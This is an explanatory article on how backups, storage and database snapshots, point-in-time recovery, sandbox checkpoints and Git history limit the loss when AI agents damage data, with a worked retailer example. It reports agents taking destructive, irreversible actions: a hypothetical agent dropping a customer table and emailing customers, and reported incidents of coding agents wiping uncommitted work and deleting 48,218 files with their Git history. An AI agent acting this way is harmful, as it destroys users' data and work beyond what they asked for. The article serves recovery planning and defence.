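# Backups, snapshots and version control as mitigation for damage caused by AI agents

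## What does a restore point do after an agent causes damage?

A restore point is a saved earlier state of data that someone can bring back after a loss. Backups, snapshots and version control all create restore points. Administrators have long used them to recover from failed disks, fires and mistyped commands. AI agents are another source of loss. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and issues commands, and one with access to a company's systems can delete or overwrite data within seconds.

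A restore point reduces the loss after an agent causes damage. In a hypothetical case, a small online retailer asks an agent to tidy up its database, and at 15:00 the agent drops the customer table, deleting the table and every row in it. Staff notice the problem, load the last backup, made at 02:00 that morning, check it and reopen the shop at 19:00. The retailer loses the 13 hours of records written between 02:00 and 15:00 and has a 4-hour outage, but without the backup it would have lost every customer record it held.

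Suppose the agent had also emailed 300 customers at 14:55, telling them their accounts were closed. Loading the backup restores the table but doesn't unsend the emails. A restore's recovery boundary is the set of things it returns to their earlier state. An external effect is a change in a system or person outside that boundary, such as a sent message or a payment.

### What an agent can touch

NIST, the US standards agency, issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in January 2026. The request describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces output, and the scaffolding passes some of that output to a tool, such as a database client. The tool works because someone has supplied credentials, such as a password, key or access token.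 If the agent logs in with the administrator's credentials, the database will run its commands exactly as it would run the administrator's. By February 2026, NIST was describing agents that work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, and manage email.

The call for evidence covers agents that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system. External state can fall on either side of the recovery boundary. For example, the retailer's customer table and the 300 emails are both external state, but the backup covers only the table.

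One risk NIST lists is that a model may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability even when no attacker has compromised it. A restore point can help with integrity and availability by bringing back data that an agent has garbled or deleted, but it cannot make a leaked file secret again. NIST also asks to what extent undos and rollbacks of agents' unwanted actions are used in practice, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled at the start of 2026.

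### Backups, snapshots and their relatives

A backup is a copy of data kept apart from the original so that it survives if the original is lost. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) advises organizations to base the frequency and scope of backups on how critical the data are and how often new information arrives. It also describes off-site storage as good business practice.

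A snapshot records a volume (a unit of disk storage), a database or a whole machine at one instant. It often shares storage with the live copy, which makes it quick to take but means that one storage failure can destroy both. In practice, the terms "snapshot" and "backup" overlap, because a snapshot copied elsewhere can serve as a backup. Google Cloud, Google's hosting business, says its separate backup systems receive "periodic snapshots" of the live ones.

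Version control systems, such as Git, record successive states of a set of files, usually source code, as commits. Version control would have helped the retailer only if someone had been committing exports of the customer table, which few people do. A checkpoint is a state that an agent tool or framework saves so that a user can rewind a session. What it covers depends on the tool, and a checkpoint of the files on a laptop does not include a table on a remote server.

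Unlike these methods, soft delete doesn't require anyone to make a copy beforehand. The system hides deleted data immediately and destroys it only after a waiting period.

A replica, which people easily mistake for a backup, is a second live copy of a database that the database software keeps in step by passing on each change. It can take over if the main server's disk dies, but it also receives deletions. MariaDB's *Replication as a Backup Solution*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source database, says that replication alone is not sufficient for backup, because the software also copies an accidental or malicious DROP DATABASE command to the replica. The retailer's replica would have lost its customer table at 15:00 or a moment later. In MySQL, a related database, even a table that survives only on the replica can be lost. According to *Replication of DROP ... IF EXISTS Statements*,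 the server passes on a DROP TABLE IF EXISTS command even when the table no longer exists on the source.

In older guidance, Swanson and colleagues give tape backup as an example for low-impact systems, and mirrored systems and disk replication as examples for the most critical ones. That ranking makes sense for floods and server failures, but it can reverse when an agent with valid credentials deletes a customer table, because the mirror copies the deletion while last night's tape still contains the table. Replicas are still useful for making backups. MariaDB recommends taking backups from the replica because an administrator can lock it or shut it down without disturbing the main server.

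### Measuring the loss

Two durations describe how well a restore went. The data-loss window is the time between the last usable restore point and the damage, which was 13 hours in the retailer's case. The recovery time is the time from the damage until service is restored, which was 4 hours. Planners set a target for each, called the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective respectively.

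The amount of data lost and the length of the outage can change independently. Hourly backups would have cut the data loss from 13 hours to less than one, without shortening the outage. A rehearsed restore procedure might have halved the outage, but the same data would still have been lost.

The 13 hours also depended partly on luck. With a nightly backup at 02:00, a deletion at 02:10 loses ten minutes of records and one at 01:50 loses almost a full day, so a realistic objective for that schedule is about 24 hours. A restore point is also usable only if it predates the damage. If the agent had scrambled the customers' addresses a week earlier without anyone noticing, every backup since then would contain the scrambled addresses, and the last usable restore point for them would be a week old.

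Swanson and colleagues add a third quantity, the maximum tolerable downtime, which is the longest disruption to the whole business process that the system's owner will accept. They advise setting the recovery time objective below it, because people may still have to reprocess data after the system is running again. The retailer's database is working at 19:00, but some orders are missing. If staff need until midnight to rebuild them from confirmation emails and payment records, the business has had nine hours of disruption.

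Shorter recovery time targets cost more to meet. A system that must come back immediately needs duplicate equipment, while one that can wait a few days can use tape. The guide recommends finding the point where the cost of the disruption and the cost of the recovery arrangements balance, and says this point will differ for every organization and system.

### Prevention and mitigation

Read-only credentials would have prevented the retailer's loss, and a rule that a person must approve any DROP command might have too. The backup helped only after the table was gone. That makes it a mitigating layer, a safeguard that reduces the consequences of a harmful event after it happens.

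The distinction between preventing damage and reducing its severity comes from safety engineering. A "bow-tie" diagram from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) puts the loss event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left stop a deviation from becoming a loss event, and barriers on the right reduce the impact. Chambers (2020), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, makes the same distinction in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, where a protection layer lowers the frequency of the undesired event and a mitigation layer lowers its severity. By this definition, backups are a mitigation layer, so a company that doubles its backups should expect its agents to delete tables as often as before. It might even see more deletions if confidence in the backups leads staff to grant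 broader permissions.

Some sources use these terms differently. The glossary of the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) defines "mitigate" as reducing the impact of a loss event, but its entry for "mitigation" also includes measures that make the event less likely. Swanson and colleagues list frequent scheduled backups among preventive controls, alongside smoke detectors and water sensors, presumably because the backup job runs before anything goes wrong. But a backup takes effect only after the damage, and that timing matters more when judging what it contributes. Swanson and colleagues also recommend prevention over recovery wherever prevention is feasible and cost-effective, and that advice applies just as much to damage caused by agents.

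### Gone at the command line, present elsewhere

After a DROP TABLE command, a typical database client prints a short confirmation and offers no undo. An agent that reads this output may well report that the data are permanently lost. That report can be honest but wrong, because the agent can check only what its own tools can reach. It would not find a backup in another account or a copy that the hosting provider has hidden.

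According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, for example, the provider's storage service keeps deleted files for 7 days by default, and customers can set the period from 7 to 90 days or turn soft delete off. Ordinary listings leave out deleted files, so a user needs a special flag to see them. A restore can also look like it failed, because a deleted bucket (a top-level storage container) restored from the command line comes back empty, and the user must restore its files in a separate operation.

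Deletion takes even longer in the provider's internal systems, which customers don't see. Google Cloud describes a recovery period of up to 30 days after a deletion request for some services. Removing the data from live systems generally takes about two months, and the data then expire from Google's own backups within about six months (180 days) of the request. That is the maximum time Google may take to destroy the data, and it does not promise to keep them that long. The internal backups exist so that Google can recover from a catastrophe of its own. Google may also destroy the encryption key early, which makes the remaining copies unreadable. Data may therefore still be recoverable after a deletion labelled "irreversible", but only for a limited time, so it is worth checking quickly.

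### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis that can help judge how much credit a restore point deserves as a safeguard. Companies developed it in the 1990s, and CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) presents it as a remedy for decisions that had sometimes gone to whoever argued loudest. The analyst takes one scenario at a time, from an initiating event (the agent drops the table) to a consequence (the retailer permanently loses its customer records). Several safeguards may stand between the two, but the analyst counts only those that qualify as independent protection layers.

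Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, sets three minimum criteria:

- **Effective.** The safeguard protects against this particular consequence when it works as designed. A nightly backup can pass for a dropped table and fail for a leaked one.
- **Independent.** It does not depend on the initiating event or on any other layer that the analyst has credited. If an operator's error starts the scenario, a safeguard that needs action from the same operator earns no credit. By the same logic, a backup that the agent's own credentials can delete is not independent of the agent.
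- **Auditable.** People can check periodically that it works. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* observes that this criterion often goes unaddressed until someone has to carry out the audit.

A layer that qualifies can still fail. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when needed. For a backup, the demand comes when staff try to load it, and they may find that the nightly job had stopped running or that nobody kept the encryption key.

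## How do storage, database and sandbox snapshots preserve an earlier state?

The retailer lost 13 hours of records because its last backup was 13 hours old. Copying a whole database takes time and disk space, so many firms do it once a night. Snapshots are quick and small enough to take far more often, and some database services can restore a database to any second of the past week. Both methods save space by storing changes instead of repeated full copies.

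### Copy-on-write

Most snapshots rely on copy-on-write, which means the system keeps the old version of any data that changes. Suppose an export of the retailer's customers fills blocks A, B, C and D of a disk volume. The file system keeps a map, which is a short list of the file's blocks.

1. The retailer takes a snapshot. The file system saves a second map that points to the same four blocks, and it copies no customer data.
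2. The agent overwrites an address in block B. The file system writes the new version to a free block, B2, so the live map is now A, B2, C, D. The snapshot's map is still A, B, C, D, and the disk holds five blocks.
3. The agent deletes the file. The file system discards the live map and would normally free all the blocks for reuse. Because the snapshot still points to A, B, C and D, it frees only B2.
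4. The retailer restores the snapshot. The file system makes the saved map the live one, and the file is back as it was at step 1, with the old address in block B.

The snapshot is fast because the file system writes only a map, no matter how large the file is. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) timed snapshots on ZFS, a copy-on-write file system, and found that each took at most 22 milliseconds, even when many ran at once.

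The snapshot is small because it needs extra space only for blocks that change later. If the agent had rewritten all four blocks, though, the disk would have held eight. The Linux kernel's *Device-mapper snapshot support* describes a variant that puts the changed chunks in a separate storage area. According to a comment in the kernel source code, a snapshot becomes unusable when that area is full. An agent that rewrites much of a volume could therefore destroy the snapshot needed to undo its changes.

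A disk failure can destroy a snapshot along with the original because both maps point to the same single copy of blocks A, C and D. For this reason, the documentation of Btrfs, a Linux file system, warns that "a snapshot is not a backup". Its examples of shared damage include a bad disk sector and an accident with the `dd` command, which an agent with administrator rights can use to write directly to the disk, bypassing the file system.

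Snapshots make backups easier. Oracle's *Managing Subvolumes and Snapshots* describes an unmodified snapshot as a stable image for making a backup. The live files can keep changing while the backup runs.

### Point-in-time recovery

Point-in-time recovery combines a base copy of the database with a log of every later change. It can therefore restore an order that a customer placed at 14:00, which a snapshot from 02:00 doesn't contain.

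Many databases already keep such a log. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains that this open-source database records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log, mainly so that it can recover from a crash. If an administrator also archives the log, the database can replay it on top of an old base copy and stop at any point the administrator chooses.

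In the retailer's case, staff would load the 02:00 copy and replay the log to 14:59:59, one second before the agent dropped the customer table. The table would lose about a second of changes instead of 13 hours' worth. Recovery may be no faster, since the server has to replay 13 hours of changes.

The stopping point matters because the log also contains the DROP command. If staff replay the log to 15:01, the database will delete the table again. But if the shop kept taking orders in another table until 16:00, restoring the whole database to 14:59:59 removes an hour of valid orders.

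Replit, which hosts apps built with its AI agent, offers this kind of recovery for the production databases that hold the live data of customers' published apps. Replit says the feature is on by default and lets users restore a database to any second in the past 7 days. Users can shorten this window to as little as 6 hours or turn the feature off, and some plans allow 28 days. A longer window uses more paid storage.

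Users can also browse the old data in a read-only view before restoring anything, which helps them find the last point when the data was intact. If someone has changed the database credentials, however, users may be unable to view history from before the change. Changing credentials is a natural first reaction when an agent has misused them, so it may be worth looking through the history before doing that.

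A restore replaces the live data, and Replit warns that a user can then go back to an even earlier point but not forward again. Replit also offers full daily snapshots, kept for 7 to 28 days depending on the plan. These give fewer restore points but don't depend on the recovery window. Replit skips them when a database has had no visitors for 24 hours and has been archived.

### Crash-consistent and application-consistent copies

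Even a copy made in a single instant can record a program's work half finished. Suppose the retailer's software records a sale by writing an order to the database and then saving an invoice as a file. A snapshot taken between the two steps contains the order but not the invoice.

A crash-consistent copy holds whatever was on the disk at one instant, as if the power had failed, so it lacks anything that was still in memory. For an application-consistent copy, the application first finishes its current work, writes its pending data to disk and holds back new work until the system has captured the state. The application must support this process, which usually requires a short pause.

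A crash-consistent copy is often good enough for a database, which has to survive power cuts anyway. PostgreSQL can start from an even less consistent copy, made by an ordinary archiving tool that reads the files one after another while they change. Replaying the log corrects any internal inconsistency, much as it does after a crash. But the log covers only the database, so it can't supply data stored elsewhere, such as the missing invoice.

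Agents make this problem more common because a single task may change files, a database and several running programs. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes snapshots between an agent's tool calls. It waits for running commands to finish, blocks new ones and freezes every process in the agent's workspace. It then records the files, the memory and the agent's position in its sequence of remote calls, and treats the snapshot as valid only if every part succeeds. Saving memory with the files lets a background program resume a half-finished write.

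### Database branches

A database branch is a separate, writable version of a database that starts from a chosen moment in the original's history. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, creates branches using copy-on-write, so a new branch shares its data with the original until one of them changes.

Replit uses these branches to let people try out old versions of their apps. According to *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), when a user previews a version from three days ago, Neon creates a branch at that timestamp without copying the data and connects a temporary server to it. Replit then loads the code from the same moment. The user's changes in the preview affect only the branch. If the user rolls back, the branch replaces the current database.

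Whether a branch prevents damage or mitigates it depends on when someone creates it. If an agent works on a branch from the start and has no credentials for production, the branch prevents damage because the agent can drop the customer table there without affecting the shop. If the agent drops the table in production, staff can mitigate the damage by creating a branch from an earlier moment to get the rows back.

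According to Replit's page on production databases, its agent can now edit an app's development database but not its production one. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory. It doesn't change the production database, which has its own point-in-time recovery. Publishing can still damage production, because Replit then applies structural changes from development, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent removed a column that the app still needed and the user published without noticing, the live data in that column would be lost and could be recovered only through a restore.

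The word "branch" comes from version control, where a programmer can usually merge a branch back into the main code. Databases are harder to merge. Neon says this is because databases, unlike code, are not text. Suppose an agent corrects addresses on a branch of a shop's database while 200 new orders arrive in production. Replacing production with the branch would delete those orders, so someone has to work out which changes to copy to production.

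A Neon guide for agent developers, updated in November 2026, describes a case in which an agent miscategorizes a batch of financial transactions and nobody notices for 10 days. Restoring production to the old snapshot would erase 10 days of users' activity. The guide advises restoring the snapshot to a new branch, rerunning the corrected agent there, and writing a script that copies the corrected transactions into production. The restore is quick, but the script is likely to take most of the effort.

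The guide has a simpler procedure for damage that someone notices at once. In its demonstration, an agent is told to add a user called Charlie and then drop the users table. Before the DROP command runs, the agent's software pauses, takes a snapshot of the database and saves the agent's own state. A second script later restores the snapshot, which brings back the table with Alice, Bob and Charlie in it. The app keeps the same database address throughout. Neon also keeps the replaced database under its old name with "(old)" added, so a mistaken restore can be undone.

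Neon defines a snapshot as a read-only saved version of a database, and a branch as a working database with its own address. It recommends snapshots for saving versions, partly because the app would have to switch to a new address to use a new branch. The free plan allows one manual snapshot and paid plans allow up to 100, so a developer needs to choose which of an agent's actions warrant a snapshot.

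### Snapshots of a whole sandbox

Agents also change things outside databases. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) calls database branching "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason, and gives the example of a running Python program with an open database connection. If only the program were copied, the copy would still write to the original database.

Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and processes. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that E2B, a cloud sandbox provider, takes a snapshot by briefly pausing the sandbox, recording its files and memory, including the running processes, and then resuming it. A developer can later start several sandboxes from the same snapshot.

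Saving memory as well as files improves recovery after a crash. Wu and colleagues took 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks, using only tasks an agent could solve when nothing went wrong. They replayed the agent's recorded actions, crashed the sandbox once at a random moment and tried to continue from saved state. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that often need programs running in the background, restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 13% of runs with one agent and 8% with another. Restoring the files too raised those rates to 28% and 42%, and restoring memory and processes as well raised both to 100%.

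On SWE-bench, which consists of code repairs, restoring the conversation and files was enough to recover from a crash in every run. A developer who uses an agent only to edit code may therefore gain little from also saving the contents of memory. Recovering from an agent's own mistake is harder in one respect, because someone first has to notice the mistake and pick a restore point that predates it.

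DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found that the state of a terminal session is also easy to lose. Many agents work in one session, where a later command may depend on the current directory or on a variable from an earlier command. DAPLab built StateFork, which lets the same agent run on different snapshot systems, and Waypoint, which saves the terminal session along with files and processes. The group compared the snapshot systems on Terminal-Bench by letting an agent try a path, return to an earlier state and try another.

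Running the agent 20 times from scratch and keeping the best attempt took over two hours and solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. With Waypoint, the agent reached the same level in under 10 minutes and then exceeded it. A system that saved files and memory but lost the terminal session did worse than one that saved only files. DAPLab attributes this to slower checkpoints and to the missing session confusing the agents. An incomplete restore can evidently be worse than a simpler one, although the test measured how many tasks the agents solved, not how well they recovered from damage.

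### The cost of saving memory

Saving memory takes much longer than saving files. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 64 simultaneous one-gigabyte memory saves took 47 seconds. When 96 sandboxes shared a server and each saved everything after every turn (one exchange between the model and its tools), tasks took up to 3.78 times as long.

Crab, the system they built, avoids most of this work. It monitors the operating system for lasting changes and saves only what a turn has altered, so it saves nothing when the agent only reads a file. Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, and even with a crash in every task, the total time stayed within 1.9% of a run without crashes or checkpoints. The researchers checked 2,063 turns by hand and found no changes that Crab had missed.

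In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) tried instead to reduce the resources each checkpoint uses. In the code-repair tasks they studied, an average step changed about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files, so copying everything mostly duplicated unchanged data.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a simpler tool that also uses layers. The original files sit in a read-only layer, and the agent's changes go into a second layer on top. If the agent deletes a folder, the tool adds a marker that hides it, but the original folder remains in the read-only layer. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the set of layers it recorded at the chosen checkpoint. Linux's standard layered file system can't change its layers while programs have files open, so DeltaBox uses a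 modified version that makes the switch in about 0.2 milliseconds.

DeltaBox saves memory using fork, an operating-system function that duplicates a running process almost instantly. The two processes share memory until one changes it, which is copy-on-write again. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. To restore, it stops the current process and forks the template. It also writes the memory to disk in the background. Restoring from disk is slower, but it is needed when DeltaBox has discarded the template to save space or when the agent had several threads or child processes running at the checkpoint.

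Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives on SWE-bench tasks in which an agent explored several solutions and often returned to an earlier one. These were the average times:

| Method | Checkpoint (ms) | Restore (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy the files, then repeat the agent's earlier actions | 313 | 14,221 |
| Incremental snapshot of a virtual machine | 648 | 2,568 |
| Copy the files and save the process memory | 568 | 610 |
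| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

The fallback restore took 9.29 milliseconds. DeltaBox's checkpoints did not noticeably delay the agent, because they ran while it was waiting for the model's next response.

These speeds matter a great deal to an agent that restores earlier states dozens of times in one task. After a single accident, the difference between a two-millisecond restore and a half-second one hardly matters, because people may need hours to notice the damage. Fast checkpoints help with damage control because a developer can take one after every action, which cuts the data-loss window inside the sandbox to one action.

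DeltaBox covers less than a full virtual-machine snapshot. It restores the agent's process and project files, but not other files in the same virtual machine. It also stores its checkpoints on that machine's disk, so they have the same weakness as the four-block snapshot.

### State outside the sandbox

None of these sandbox systems can return a remote database to its earlier state.

Planarian partly closes this gap. It routes the agent's database commands through an intermediate program that saves the affected rows before each change. To roll back, the program undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring the old rows and deleting any new ones. It rejects commands it cannot undo. Guo and colleagues tested it on 50 database tasks and found that it added about 3% to the running time. The prototype handles only database commands, and its guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the same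 data, which isn't the case for a shop with customers online.

Memory snapshots can also preserve data that their owner doesn't want kept, such as passwords. The manual of Crabbox, a tool for running commands on rented machines, warns that checkpoints may contain secrets. It adds that users can't delete container snapshots on the cloud provider Cloudflare, and that these expire 30 days after they were created or last restored.

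The table below compares the four mechanisms. Retention depends heavily on the provider and the plan.

| Mechanism | What it captures | Cost | Usual retention | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage snapshot | All files on a volume at one instant | Milliseconds to take; space grows with later changes | Until someone deletes it or, on some systems, its space fills up | Data still in memory; later changes; failure of the disk |
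| Point-in-time recovery | A database at any moment in the window | Storage for a base copy and a log; time to replay | 7 days by default at Replit, up to 28 on some plans | Code and files outside the database; good records written after the chosen moment |
| Database branch | Structure and data at one moment, as a separate working database | No full copy at the start; merging data back can take manual work | Until someone deletes it; Neon's history for Replit apps typically reached back up to 7 days in 2025 | Later changes in production; files and running programs |
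| Sandbox snapshot | Files, memory and running processes | From about 11 ms (DeltaBox) to 1 second (E2B) to take | Often only as long as the task; 30 days from creation or last restore at Cloudflare | Remote databases and other services; sent messages and payments |

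## What can Git and coding-agent checkpoints bring back?

Many developers run a coding agent directly in a project folder on their own computer, without sandbox snapshots. Their restore points are the project's Git history and any checkpoints the agent tool saves. Git can recover almost anything committed, even after an agent deletes the branch that contained it, but it can't recover files it never stored. A project folder usually contains several such files in the middle of a day's work.

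### How Git stores a version

Git keeps its data in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project folder. Suppose the retailer's developer writes a script called `refunds.py`.

1. The developer stages the file with `git add`. Git writes a compressed copy of the contents into `.git` as an object called a blob, and names it with a hash, a long number computed from the contents. It also adds the file's name and hash to the index, a list of what the next commit will contain.
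2. The developer runs `git commit`. Git writes a listing of the project's file names and their blobs, then a commit object that points to this listing and to the previous commit.
3. Git moves the branch. A branch is just a pointer holding the hash of one commit, and `main` now points to the new one.

A commit works much like the saved map in a file-system snapshot, because unchanged files share their blobs with earlier commits. Git doesn't alter a commit after writing it. A hard reset moves the branch pointer to another commit, and deleting a branch removes the pointer, but both leave the commits in `.git`.

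To recover an abandoned commit, a user needs its hash. Git's reflog, which exists only on the user's computer, records each commit the user moves to. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates recovery on a project with five commits. A hard reset to the third removes the last two from the normal history. The command `git reflog` lists their hashes, and creating a new branch at the newest one brings both back. The demonstration then deletes that branch and the whole reflog, but `git fsck --full`, which can list objects that nothing points to, still finds the lost commit and labels it "dangling".

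### When Git deletes abandoned objects

Git's cleanup command, `git gc` (for "garbage collect"), deletes only unreachable objects. An object is reachable if Git can get to it by following pointers from a branch, a tag, the index or a reflog entry. The Git manual gives these default periods:

| What Git keeps | Default period |
|---|---|
| Reflog entries | 90 days |
| Reflog entries for commits that the current branch no longer leads to | 30 days |
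| Unreachable objects | 2 weeks from when Git last wrote or updated them |

If an agent discards a commit with a hard reset, the developer has about 30 days to recover it, because the reflog still points to it. A blob that was staged but never committed has no reflog entry, so the developer may have only two weeks to recover it. In practice, both may last longer. Automatic cleanup starts only when about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles (bundles of compressed objects) have built up, and a small project can take a long time to reach either number.

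An agent can also reduce these periods to zero. Git's instructions for removing a large file from a project's history include deleting the reflog, running `git gc` and, for complete removal, immediately pruning every unreachable object. An agent asked to purge a leaked password would have good reason to take the same steps.

This has also happened by accident. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch describes a history rewrite with `git filter-repo`, which also ran the garbage collector and permanently deleted the lost commits. The developer spent a few hours guiding the coding agent through its session logs, which recorded what it had read and written. This recovered most of the files in full, but not the Git history.

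### Five files after a hard reset and a clean

Suppose the shop's project folder contains these files:

- `orders.py`, a new file that the developer added in this morning's commit
- `refunds.py`, a new file that the developer has staged but not committed
- `prices.py`, which the developer committed last week and has edited for an hour since, without staging the edits
- `notes.md`, an untracked file, meaning that nobody has ever added it to Git
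- `.env`, a settings file containing the payment provider's key, which the project's configuration tells Git to ignore

An agent that wants a clean starting point might run `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back by one commit and makes the tracked files match that commit. It might then run `git clean -f -x`, which deletes untracked files, including ignored ones. Git's manual suggests combining the two commands to get a "pristine working directory" for testing a build.

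| File | What happens to it | What survives | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.py` | The reset removes it from the folder | The whole file | Look up the old commit in `git reflog` and create a branch there |
| `refunds.py` | The reset removes it from the folder and the index | The contents as last staged, without the file name | `git fsck` lists a dangling blob, and `git show` prints it |
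| `prices.py` | The reset replaces it with the committed version | Last week's version | It is already in the folder; Git has no copy of the hour's edits |
| `notes.md` | The reset leaves it alone; the clean deletes it | Nothing | Only outside Git |
| `.env` | The reset leaves it alone; the clean deletes it because of `-x` | Nothing | Only outside Git |

Recovering `refunds.py` can be tedious in a busy project, because someone may have to open dozens of nameless blobs to find the right one. The edits to `prices.py` are harder to recover. Packt's *Other recommendations*, from a book on Git, points out that Git cannot distinguish an accidental hard reset from a deliberate one, so it discards the edits either way.

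As a safeguard, Git by default won't run `git clean` without either `-f`, which allows the deletion, or `-n`, which only lists what the command would delete. But an agent can supply `-f` as easily as a person can.

yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* describes reports from three unconnected users, made between 25 April and 8 May 2026, that the coding agent Claude Code had destroyed their uncommitted work with Git commands. Committing everything before the agent started would have helped. In the shop's folder, it would have made four of the five files fully recoverable and left only `.env` unprotected.

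### Force pushes and deleted branches

Developers usually share commits by pushing them to a server, such as GitHub's. An ordinary push adds commits to the server's branch, while a force push replaces that branch with the sender's version, even if this drops commits other people have pushed.

Other people's copies are then the best place to look. Cloning a repository normally downloads the project's entire history, so a colleague who fetched the latest changes at noon still has everything the server's branch contained at noon. In their copy, a marker called `origin/main` records where the server's branch was at the last fetch, and garbage collection keeps whatever it points to. If the colleague fetches again after the force push, Git moves the marker, but the old position normally remains in the colleague's reflog. Either way, they can push the old commit back to the server.

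A clone last updated at noon doesn't include commits pushed later, which exist only on their writer's computer and perhaps on the server. It also doesn't include other people's uncommitted files or reflogs. Build servers often use shallow clones, which contain only the most recent commits, so they may lack the older history needed for recovery.

Developers can recover deleted branches in a similar way. If the agent deletes a branch on the developer's computer, the general reflog still lists any commits the developer made there. If it deletes the server's copy, every clone that had fetched the branch keeps it until someone fetches in that clone with the `--prune` option, which removes markers for branches that no longer exist on the server.

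The server may still hold the dropped commits for a while as unreachable objects. They are harder to find there because Git doesn't keep a reflog by default on a server-side repository. Recovering them requires the commit hash, which may appear in a build log or on a code-review page. GitHub can also restore the deleted branch of a closed pull request (a proposal to merge changes). Hosting services set their own cleanup schedules, so it makes sense to contact them early.

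Branch protection can prevent some damage to a repository. On GitHub, a protected branch rejects force pushes and deletions by default, although administrators can bypass the rule unless the settings forbid it. Teams typically protect `main` but not the working branches, where an agent does most of its work. An agent with permission to push can still add a bad commit to a protected branch, but that damage is mild because the previous commit is still there.

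### When an agent deletes the repository itself

Recovery on the developer's own computer depends on the `.git` folder, which is usually in the folder where the agent works. In September 2026, a developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds, along with the project's local Git history.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, retells the developer's explanation. The agent had to update a mirror (a test copy of the project) and wrote its own script to delete the old one. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

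Git's index survived, but the stored file contents and the history did not, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Git could therefore still list thousands of file names whose contents were gone. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk volume, but the coverage doesn't mention any files recovered that way.

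The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a recent push to a remote repository would have preserved every committed file. Some hosts do this for the user. Replit, for example, sets up a second remote repository called `gitsafe-backup`. Users can replace a corrupted `.git` folder from it, which restores the history without changing the working files.

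### What usually lies outside Git

The retailer's repository may contain the script that creates the customer table, but not the rows in it.

Developers keep passwords and keys out of Git because every full clone includes every version of every file. A key that someone commits once stays in the history even if the next commit removes it. The `.env` file was on the ignore list for this reason, so no clone could replace it. The developer would need a copy in a password manager or a new key from the payment provider.

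Large media files cause trouble for the same reason. In Git's demonstration, someone commits an archive of about 5 megabytes to a project of about 2 kilobytes and removes it in the next commit. Everyone who later clones the project still downloads almost 5 megabytes. Many teams therefore tell Git to ignore large files or use an extension called Git LFS, which stores a small text pointer in Git and the file itself in separate storage. Going back to an old commit restores the pointer, but the file comes back only if the separate storage still has it.

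### Edit backups and shadow repositories

Most of the losses in the five-file example happened because nobody had committed the work. Several coding agents now save their own checkpoints without waiting for a commit.

One method is to back up each file just before the agent edits it. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes software that does this through the dedicated tools it gives the model for writing and editing files. Rewinding restores the old contents and deletes any files the agent has created. The backups take little space because the software copies only the files it is about to change. But if the agent changes a file with a shell command, such as `sed -i`, the software makes no copy.

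The other method commits the state of the project folder to a shadow repository, a second Git repository that leaves the project's own history unchanged. Because the tool records the folder and not just its own edits, it also captures changes made by shell commands. *Safe to Resume?* notes that such checkpoints generally leave out running programs, installed software and files outside the chosen folder, which a full sandbox snapshot would include.

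### Claude Code, Cline and Hermes

Claude Code uses edit backups. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, use shadow repositories.

| | Claude Code | Cline | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| When it saves | Before each user prompt | After each tool use, including commands | Before file edits and listed destructive commands, at most once per folder per turn |
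| What it covers | Files that the agent changes with its editing tools | Project files, including ones the project's Git doesn't track | Project files up to 10 MB each, minus excluded folders |
| How long it keeps them | The 100 latest checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days after the last save | No default limit | 20 per project and 500 MB in total; deleted after 7 days without activity in the project |

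In both May and September 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed changes made by shell commands as untracked. Rewinding would therefore not reverse the reset and clean in the shop's folder. If Claude had edited `prices.py` with its own tools earlier in the session, a backup of that file might exist. Claude Code also doesn't restore edits by most subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and it skips files that are links to other files. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

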